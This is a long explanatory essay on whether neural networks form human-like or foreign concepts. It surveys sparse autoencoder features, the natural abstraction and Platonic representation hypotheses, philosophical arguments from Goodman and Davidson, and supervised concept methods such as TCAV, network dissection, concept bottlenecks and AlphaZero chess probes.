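# Do neural networks use human concepts? Features that have no name in human language

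## What would it mean for a network to have a concept people lack?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to recover those steps. They mostly report their findings in everyday vocabulary, such as that one part of a model responds to dogs, another to words of praise, and another to spelling mistakes. This practice assumes that the network sorts the world roughly as people do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start instead from the premise that people and machines form different concepts. They expect even a machine's notion of sentiment (whether a text is positive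 or negative) to differ from the human one on close inspection.

Judging between these positions requires defining "a concept people lack". The phrase covers several situations, some of them quite ordinary.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A neuron supplies one number in this list, and it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis for large language models.

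A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents internally. Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose φ is the direction for "blue" and h is the activation for the current token. The dot product φᵀh measures how strongly "blue" is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should make the model more likely to mention blue things. Under this assumption, the whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. Some known features do not fit this model, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

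The word "feature" also causes confusion because researchers use it for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain much of the confusion with a philosophical distinction between a vehicle, the internal pattern that represents something, and its content, the outside condition it represents. A feature lacks a name when researchers have no word for its content, even if they can specify the vehicle, such as a direction, exactly.

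To find directions without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a small second network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f), which is the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty S that discourages the use of many entries. Typically fewer than 1% of the entries are above zero for any one token. Each entry of f is a latent, and its column in W_dec is its direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns the 3,584 numbers of an activation in Gemma-2-9b, an open language model, into 16,384 latents.

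A latent has an index number but no description. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. A latent that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might be labelled "mathematics", and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" might be labelled "misspellings". Because tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, a language model now usually writes the labels, and researchers score each label by how well it predicts where the latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels based only on the texts with the strongest activity scored worse than labels based on texts from the whole range of activity.

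### Concepts with and without words

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means information that helps with a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds. They test a candidate concept by passing it to another agent, human or machine, and checking whether that agent gets better at the task. Words are not part of this definition, and Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.

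Schut and colleagues then draw two overlapping circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for those machines have. The overlap, M∩H, holds the concepts they share. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. H−M holds the concepts only humans have, and M−H those only machines have. The standard example of M−H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

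H is less clearly defined than the drawing suggests. The 2025 paper refers to the human "vocabulary", while an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), refers to a "representational space". These can differ a good deal, since most people can recognise a friend by her walk but could not describe it to a stranger. A feature without a name may therefore lie well inside the overlap. H also depends on whether it covers one person's knowledge or everybody's. Researchers can estimate H for chess from a long record of human knowledge, but few other fields are so well documented.

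### Four ways to lack a name

In the mildest case, a feature has no single word for it but is easy to describe in a phrase. For example, a latent might be active on the first word after a closing quotation mark. English has no noun for this, but hardly anyone would call it a foreign concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a real case. The study looked for latents matching each of the 26 letters of the alphabet in 36 sparse autoencoders, a total of 936 pairs. Only 5% of the pairs produced an approximate match. In 55%, the latent covered almost all of the letter's tokens, along with many others that had the letter somewhere near the start. "The letter near the start" describes these latents clearly, but a hurried labeller would have wrongly written down the letter alone.

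Arguably, a long enough phrase could describe any nameless feature. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a description may always be possible, but doubt that it can replace a word. Dutch speakers use "gezelligheid" for a warm, cosy and sociable atmosphere, which English speakers have to describe each time. Without the word "house", people would also have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining terms, but it does not show that the features are beyond human understanding.

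Other features can be described exactly only in mathematical or technical language. A latent might, for example, be active on the numbers 3, 5, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 20, and silent on 2, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13. Most readers would see no pattern, but the latent responds to numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 11 as some square number does (14 leaves 3, and so does 25). *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a similar case from practice, in which a small network learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, and only people who knew the relevant mathematics could understand how it worked. Only a minority of people have the vocabulary for a feature of this kind, and other features may need technical terms that no specialist has invented yet.

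People can learn some features from examples but not from a description. Imagine a latent in an image network that activates on photographs of bread dough ready for the oven. Suppose novices who read a baker's description ("smooth, springy, slightly tacky") do little better than guess, while novices who sort two hundred labelled photographs get most new ones right. Psychologists have long studied such categories. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* gives the example of a group whose members are mostly small, mostly round and mostly shiny, but which no single property defines. People can learn the group through practice, by associating properties with responses.

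There is no sharp line between technical features and those that people learn only from examples. In *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults*, participants sorted items that had four two-valued properties. The experimenters made one property irrelevant, scored each of the others +1 or −1, and put an item in category A if the three scores added up to more than zero. This rule is easy to put into words, since it only requires that at least two of the three properties score +1. But the participants weren't told the rule, and their best strategy was to weigh the cues together without stating one. So whether a feature "has a description" depends partly on whether one asks the person who built the category or the person who has to learn it.

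Finally, people may be unable to learn some features at all. A latent's strength might depend on faint relations among ten thousand pairs of pixels, with no small subset of them predicting it. Volunteers might practise for months with feedback and still be guessing, even though a second network trained on the same examples gets new cases right. The network's weights give a complete formula for the latent, but the formula is as long as the computation it is meant to explain. The latent could still be a concept under Schut and colleagues' definition, because it transfers to another network.

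Claims that a concept is unlearnable need care, because learning depends on both the learner and the teaching. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* notes that some people learn category-learning tasks quickly while others struggle to learn them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. They propose that a language model could provide that guidance and fit its lessons to what the learner already knows. Volunteers who cannot learn a feature unaided might therefore learn it with a good tutor.

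### Strangeness that comes from the method

These four cases apply only if the latent corresponds to something the network uses. A latent can also look strange because the autoencoder has merged or split the real features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain how autoencoders come to merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The penalty on active latents favours the second solution, although "blue square" is not a unit in the network. To test real latents for this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned.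 It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Those parts are obviously related, but if the latent had merged two unrelated features, a reader could easily have mistaken the mixture for an alien concept.

Dividing words among latents also produces odd categories. In the *DECODE* study, one latent was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a neighbouring latent only on "state". An accurate label for the first would be "words beginning with *sta*, except *state*". This sounds like a category people have never needed, but the exception is only an accident of how the autoencoder divided the words. Both latents' labels looked faithful when the experts read them separately, and the experts noticed the fault only when they compared the two.

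Calling a division wrong presupposes that the network has one true set of parts, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one, and a coarse and a fine dictionary might both be useful in the same way. The objection is fair, but a weaker form of the distinction survives. If a latent looks strange under one decomposition but not under another that rebuilds the activations equally well, its strangeness is not evidence that the network has a foreign concept.

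How a latent looks to people is weak evidence for or against its being a real feature. Researchers long suspected that "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens, were by-products of training, until *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified real features among them, including ones that track position in the text. In the *DECODE* study, three experts each took only about a hundred latents to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to nearly all the rest of the 16,384. This placed between 43% and 46% of the latents in a category for those with no coherent pattern. A feature that people can learn only from many examples would probably end up there too, since the experts had twenty example texts per latent and about a minute for each judgement.

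*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, in its baseline model, nearly three quarters of a unit's response fell on tokens that no named concept explained. This unexplained part was reproducible, and the study ruled out both sampling noise and a mixture of several smaller concepts. It left open whether spelling, word structure or position might explain the remainder, in which case a simple phrase could be enough to describe it.

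### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

The first check below is whether a latent reflects a feature at all, because there is no point in teaching people an artifact of the method.

1. Repeat the extraction with other random starting points and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for the model Llama 3 8B, identical except for the random seed, shared only 30% of their latents. In a smaller model, latents that recurred across seeds were easier to label on average, but many that did not recur also had good labels. A latent that fails to return is suspect, and no more than that.

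2. Take the latent apart with a second autoencoder, and read it next to its closest neighbours. If familiar features emerge, the strangeness came from the method.

3. Test whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing the feature removes the matching behaviour, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. A good label cannot replace this test: Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that latents from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, often got label scores similar to those from trained ones.

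4. Try short phrases, and check them on new texts, on weak as well as strong activity, and on the whole vocabulary. A phrase that predicts the latent's activity throughout puts it in the mildest class.

5. Where phrases fail, ask specialists for a formula or a technical description. It has to be much shorter than the computation it describes, and it has to predict new cases.

6. Teach people. One group gets examples with feedback, another gets the best available description, and a third gets examples from a random direction, to allow for the effect of practice. If only the first group can sort new cases, people can learn the feature from examples and not from a description.

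7. If every group fails, vary the learners, the number of examples and the tutoring, and train another network on the same examples. Success by the network and continued failure by people would support the claim that the feature is beyond human learning, at least for the people and methods tried. If the network fails as well, the latent may be an artefact after all, and the first three checks deserve another look.

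## What reasons are there to expect shared or foreign concepts?

Neural networks might form the same concepts as people because both learn about the same world, but they might also form different ones because their senses, purposes and amounts of memory differ from ours. Researchers made both arguments before they could look far inside large models, and each argument has a step that needs more support than it usually gets.

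### A world with small summaries

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out one case for shared concepts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to predict its effects needs only its temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions scramble the rest of the information before it reaches them. Likewise, a gear consists of countless atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox.

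Let X be the detailed state of one part of the world and Y the state of a part far away. A summary F(X) is a good abstraction if P(Y | X) = P(Y | F(X)), so someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about Y from the remaining details of X. Wentworth hypothesizes that such summaries are usually tiny compared with the systems they describe, that they are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones.

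Two claims need separate evidence: that a few numbers can summarise the information distant parts of a system carry about each other, and that these summaries match human concepts. A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarises a follow-up experiment that simulated a random network of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between three and ten numbers captured the information each region carried about the other. This supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

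The link to human concepts is the weakest part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth grants that people on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow. He claims only that natural abstractions are well separated, so two minds with a concept of snow will have the same one. He argues that people could not otherwise learn what a word means from a handful of examples.

He also gives the example of the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree. It is a natural abstraction because it helps to predict other, distant trees, but it is too large for a human brain to hold. People can refer to it and reason about it without knowing what it contains. Another commenter points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may lack other concepts that are just as natural. So even if the hypothesis is true, people may not yet have words for some natural abstractions.

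*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how a network could learn the structure of the world. Writers mention neighbouring months in similar contexts, so a language model that predicts text well arranges the months in a loop. Goodfire also trained a small network to predict the next picture of a car driving in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve, and when the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car moved smoothly in the predicted picture. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which structure to look for.

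In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Chris Olah and his colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features, and similar connections between them, form in different networks and on different tasks. As evidence they offered a few features that recur in several image networks, including one that responds to curves and another that responds to a boundary between fine and smooth texture. The second is easy to describe but has no everyday name. They called the hypothesis speculative and left open whether such simple visual features were typical.

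### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed that networks with different tasks, and even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only pictures and texts.

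Testing this requires a way to compare two networks whose activations have different lengths and unrelated axes. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Suppose one of them shows a lighthouse. The vision model gives the ten pictures whose activations are closest to the lighthouse's, and the language model gives the ten captions closest to the lighthouse's caption. If three of the captions belong to three of the pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.3. Formally, the score for item i is

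sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k,

where each N is a set of k nearest neighbours and k = 10. The researchers averaged this over all items, repeated it for every pairing of layers and reported the highest result. Two unrelated sets of activations would score about 0.01 on a single pairing.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text resembled vision models more closely. The highest similarity score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap between that and 1 was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

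"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations are suitable for a network that has to do many tasks. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

They also prove a result for an idealised world made of separate events. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things paired at random. With perfect training, such a network represents items a and b so that

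f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so the two networks learn the same similarities.

Pictures and captions don't meet that condition, because a caption fits many pictures and a picture has many possible captions. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest that the information two sources share limits how far networks trained on them can agree.

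### What survived the retests

Later studies have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give wider networks higher scores even when their activations are random and independent. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs is more likely to be high by chance. The researchers shuffled the captions many times to see what scores chance would produce, and corrected for that. After the correction, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centred kernel alignment, a common whole-arrangement measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. This suggests that the networks' representations were similar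 in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may be only loosely similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matched the caption with one about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the size of the collection cannot explain the whole drop. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models remained when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude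 that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

They also found that, among the newest language models, better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than detail. Agreement scores on the better captions passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items at a time, so their results restore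 the trend for broad categories but don't change the disagreement over details.

Training does not always make networks more similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity on centred kernel alignment, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of measure to be inflated, so the untrained models' score may mostly show how high it can go without any learning. Either way, a high score is not reliable evidence of shared knowledge.

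*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this more directly, because it examines what activations do. For each word, the researchers find the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation largely maps these directions from one model onto those of another. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of a picture inside a vision-language model, the second model's output named a different object in that region. This is good evidence that part of what the models represent is shared. But the method starts from a list of words or named image classes, so it cannot show whether the models also share features that have no word.

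### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Networks often have the same data, designs and training methods, and any of these can lead them to concepts that they share with each other but not with people. For example, two networks that learn to find tumours in scans from the same hospitals might both come to rely on a faint noise pattern that one brand of scanner produces. They would agree closely with each other, but no radiologist would recognise the pattern they were using.

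Even if the Platonic hypothesis were entirely correct, networks could still have concepts foreign to humans. The hypothesis says that networks converge on a representation of reality, and reality contains regularities that people have never noticed. Two very capable networks might both find them. The concepts that machines share with each other can therefore extend well outside H, Schut and colleagues' circle of human concepts.

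*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on distinctions that people also draw. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions in these experiments, which favours categories that people care about. Huh and colleagues also describe a bias in their own field, where developers often try to imitate human abilities and keep the designs that succeed. Models may therefore come to resemble people even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

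### Reasons to expect foreign concepts

The most obvious reason to expect foreign concepts is a difference in senses. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the world as one kind of animal perceives it. A tick's world is made up of differences in temperature, and a bat's is made up of echoes. They also cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk, because its life is so unlike ours. A language model has no body and has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a similar gap between its concepts and ours is at least conceivable.

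Concepts also depend on what they are used for, even among people. A comment on Wentworth's post describes how traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island beside their route and track its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. The navigators found the anthropologists' maps hard to follow. Both groups had human brains and knew the same ocean, but had learned different methods of crossing it. Researchers eventually worked out what the third island was for, so concepts can differ a great deal and still be learnable.

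A learner with little memory has to group together things that a learner with more memory can distinguish. Another comment gives the example of a small model that uses a single concept of strength, where a bigger model separates grip strength from arm strength. A large model could make so many distinctions like this that nobody could learn them all, even though each one is simple.

Larger models might still close the gap between human and machine concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. First, people still cannot explain why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes transforms a model's response. Second, a machine that surpasses people can do things that people don't know how to do, so the researchers expect the gap to widen. But better performance does not require new concepts. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication, and a chess program can find a better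 move by applying familiar criteria to more positions. Superhuman performance is a good reason to look for foreign concepts but only weak evidence that they exist.

Olah has suggested that both sides could be right at different levels of model capability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, reports Olah's conjecture that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones are harder because their abstractions are confused. Under this conjecture, as models approach human ability, their abstractions become crisp and familiar, and interpretation gets easier again. Beyond that point, models use increasingly alien abstractions and become harder to interpret. The conjecture gives no units for capability or ease of interpretation, and "human ability" is not a single point, since a model can be far ahead of people at one task and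 behind at another. If the conjecture is right, success in interpreting today's models is poor evidence that we will be able to interpret much stronger ones.

### Features that make no sense on their own

Many hopes for interpretability depend on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on separate directions, each with its own job, and that a person could understand each job. Researchers have found many directions with clear meanings, but these examples do not show that everything in a network takes this form. Even if it does, most of the directions could still be unintelligible to people.

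A computer program that repeats a step keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter is a distinct item that the program needs to work, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a direction in a language model held such a counter, researchers who collected the texts that activate it might find no pattern. They would have to understand the procedure it belongs to before they could understand the counter. Whether large models contain many features like this is unknown, and the usual labelling methods are badly suited to finding out. A direction with no apparent meaning could be a counter, or it could indicate that the network does not compute with separate features.

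### Grue, and the limits of translation

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives a reason to doubt that a network with enough data would reliably pick out human categories. In his example, adapted here with a later date, something is "grue" if it is first examined before 2050 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit both categories, but the categories lead to conflicting predictions about the color of emeralds first examined in 2050 or later.

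Whether green is simpler than grue (green if examined before 2050, and otherwise blue) depends on which words a language treats as basic. If a language had basic words for grue and its opposite, "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, and otherwise green), its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen. To them, green would be the complicated category. Goodman's answer was that people prefer green because they have long used it successfully for predictions. A network has no such history, except for what it absorbs from human text. It has its own biases, including the tendency towards simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe, but what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Two categories can also match on all the training data and differ only on new cases, so a feature that seems to mean "green" may turn out to mean something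 else.

Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued against the idea of a set of concepts so foreign that nobody could translate any of it. To treat a stranger's noises as speech, a listener has to interpret some of them as claims about the world, which requires assuming that the stranger mostly believes sensible things. If none of the noises could be translated, the listener would have no reason to think they were a language.

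Partial failures are less clear-cut. Davidson imagines a companion who sees a ketch (a kind of two-masted sailing boat) and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. We can make sense of this puzzle because we agree with him about nearly everything else, but Davidson thought there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. The same difficulty arises with a latent that is active on most sarcastic texts and also on some sincere compliments. One researcher might describe it as a faulty detector of sarcasm, and another might describe it as an accurate detector of something that has no name.

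Davidson's argument therefore allows for nameless features, provided that people can understand enough of the network around them. It also applies only partly to networks. Davidson's listener can observe only what the stranger says and does, whereas researchers can remove a direction from a network and see which abilities get worse, or test whether learning it helps a second network. So they can gather evidence that a feature does something before anyone can translate it.

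## Do supervised concept methods find only what researchers look for?

Many methods for finding concepts in a network are supervised, meaning that they learn from examples that people have labelled. Researchers choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, and test whether the network's activations differ between the two groups. These methods can provide good evidence that a network represents a human concept, but they can find only the concepts that researchers chose to test.

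### From labelled examples to a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Suppose researchers want to know whether an image network represents stripes. They show it photographs of striped things and random photographs, and record the activation h at one layer for each. They fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the striped photographs and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new photographs correctly, the layer contains information about stripes.

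A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore added a step that measures how the concept affects the output. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), takes the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary as the concept vector v. Let z(h) be the score that the rest of the network gives to the answer "zebra" when the layer's activation is h. The sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes, for one photograph, is the change in that score per small step along v:

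S = lim(ε→0) [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h)·v.

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. If a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 85 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.85.

Any set of photographs yields a vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they confirmed that red matters for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras. They also sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and pinstripes came first. The vector reflected what chief executives tend to wear, along with anything else the example pictures shared.

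TCAV defines a concept by examples, so the concept doesn't need a name. Researchers could give it fifty pictures that seem to belong together, even if they can't say why. But they would have to notice the resemblance first, so the method cannot reveal a category nobody has thought to collect examples of.

### Lists built into the method

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from the network's units and looked for a name for each. They assembled pictures with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and made every label correspond to an English word. For each unit, they marked the places in the pictures where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these places with the ones labelled for each concept:

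IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio is above 0.04, so an overlap of just over 4% of the combined area is enough. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that units often respond only weakly to the concepts they supposedly represent. He also requires that removing or altering the unit changes the concept's role in the prediction, which overlap cannot show.

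Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their collection. They tested the method's labels on units that people had already described consistently. In the last layer they examined, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the method's labels, because the collection had too few colours and textures to describe those units. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". Such features have ordinary descriptions, but they seem nameless or get the wrong name because the collection lacks the right concept.

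*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks trained to first predict concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour, and then name the species using only those predictions. This doesn't guarantee that the network reasons in human terms, because each prediction is usually a graded number, such as a 0.83 probability of yellow wings, which can carry information unrelated to the named concept.

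Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, and a classifier given only those answers should have been right 50% of the time. Their classifier was right 69% of the time. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, so the probability the model assigns to "is a 4" can help identify a digit even when the digit isn't a 4.

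In another experiment, the correct output was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the bottleneck had room for only two of them. When those two disagree, the third determines the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true labels of the two properties reached 0.875, while the bottleneck model reached 0.999 because information about the missing property had leaked through the units named for the other two. Some leakage remained when they trained the concepts separately, added spare unnamed units or forced the units to be uncorrelated.

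In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models often encode extra information in their concepts because doing so makes the models more accurate. A model can therefore rely on information that has no name even when every unit in its bottleneck has a familiar label. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using this fault to check the list of concepts, which may be wrong for the task if graded scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no labels do.

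### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* is the best-known search for human concepts in a superhuman system. The researchers treated a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. "Bishop pair", for example, gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that adds up scores for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many details of pawn structure.

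They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games. For each concept they trained a separate linear probe at each of the network's 20 main layers, and did so again at many points during its million training steps. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on only a few of the 16,384 numbers in an activation. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

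where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Probes recovered many of the concepts, including some complicated ones. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, about when AlphaZero was discovering the standard openings. The researchers then used a handful of concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. Material helped the prediction from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility helped from about 32,000. A second training run produced much the same pattern.

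Other concepts, disproportionately those about pawns, scored low even at their peak, and a few stayed near zero throughout. AlphaZero may lack these concepts, or it may spread them over more numbers than the penalty allowed a probe to use. Scores for threats and for some measures of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use this information to compute its answer and then discard it, so a study of the final layer alone would have missed it.

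A probe's errors can also hint that the network's version of a familiar concept differs from the human one. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to partly account for them itself.

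r² measures how well the activations predict a concept, not how much of the activations the concept explains. A perfect probe for the bishop pair might need only one direction in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Probes could therefore succeed for every concept on the list and still leave most of the network's computation unexamined.

A high score also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept, since the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies it. Researchers would normally check by changing only the concept, but this is seldom possible in chess. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its own king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Changing the network's activations directly would better test whether it uses the concept, but might put the network in a state that no real position produces.

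### How the probe and its data shape the answer

A flexible enough probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's success on the real tags is better evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe was much worse at memorising.

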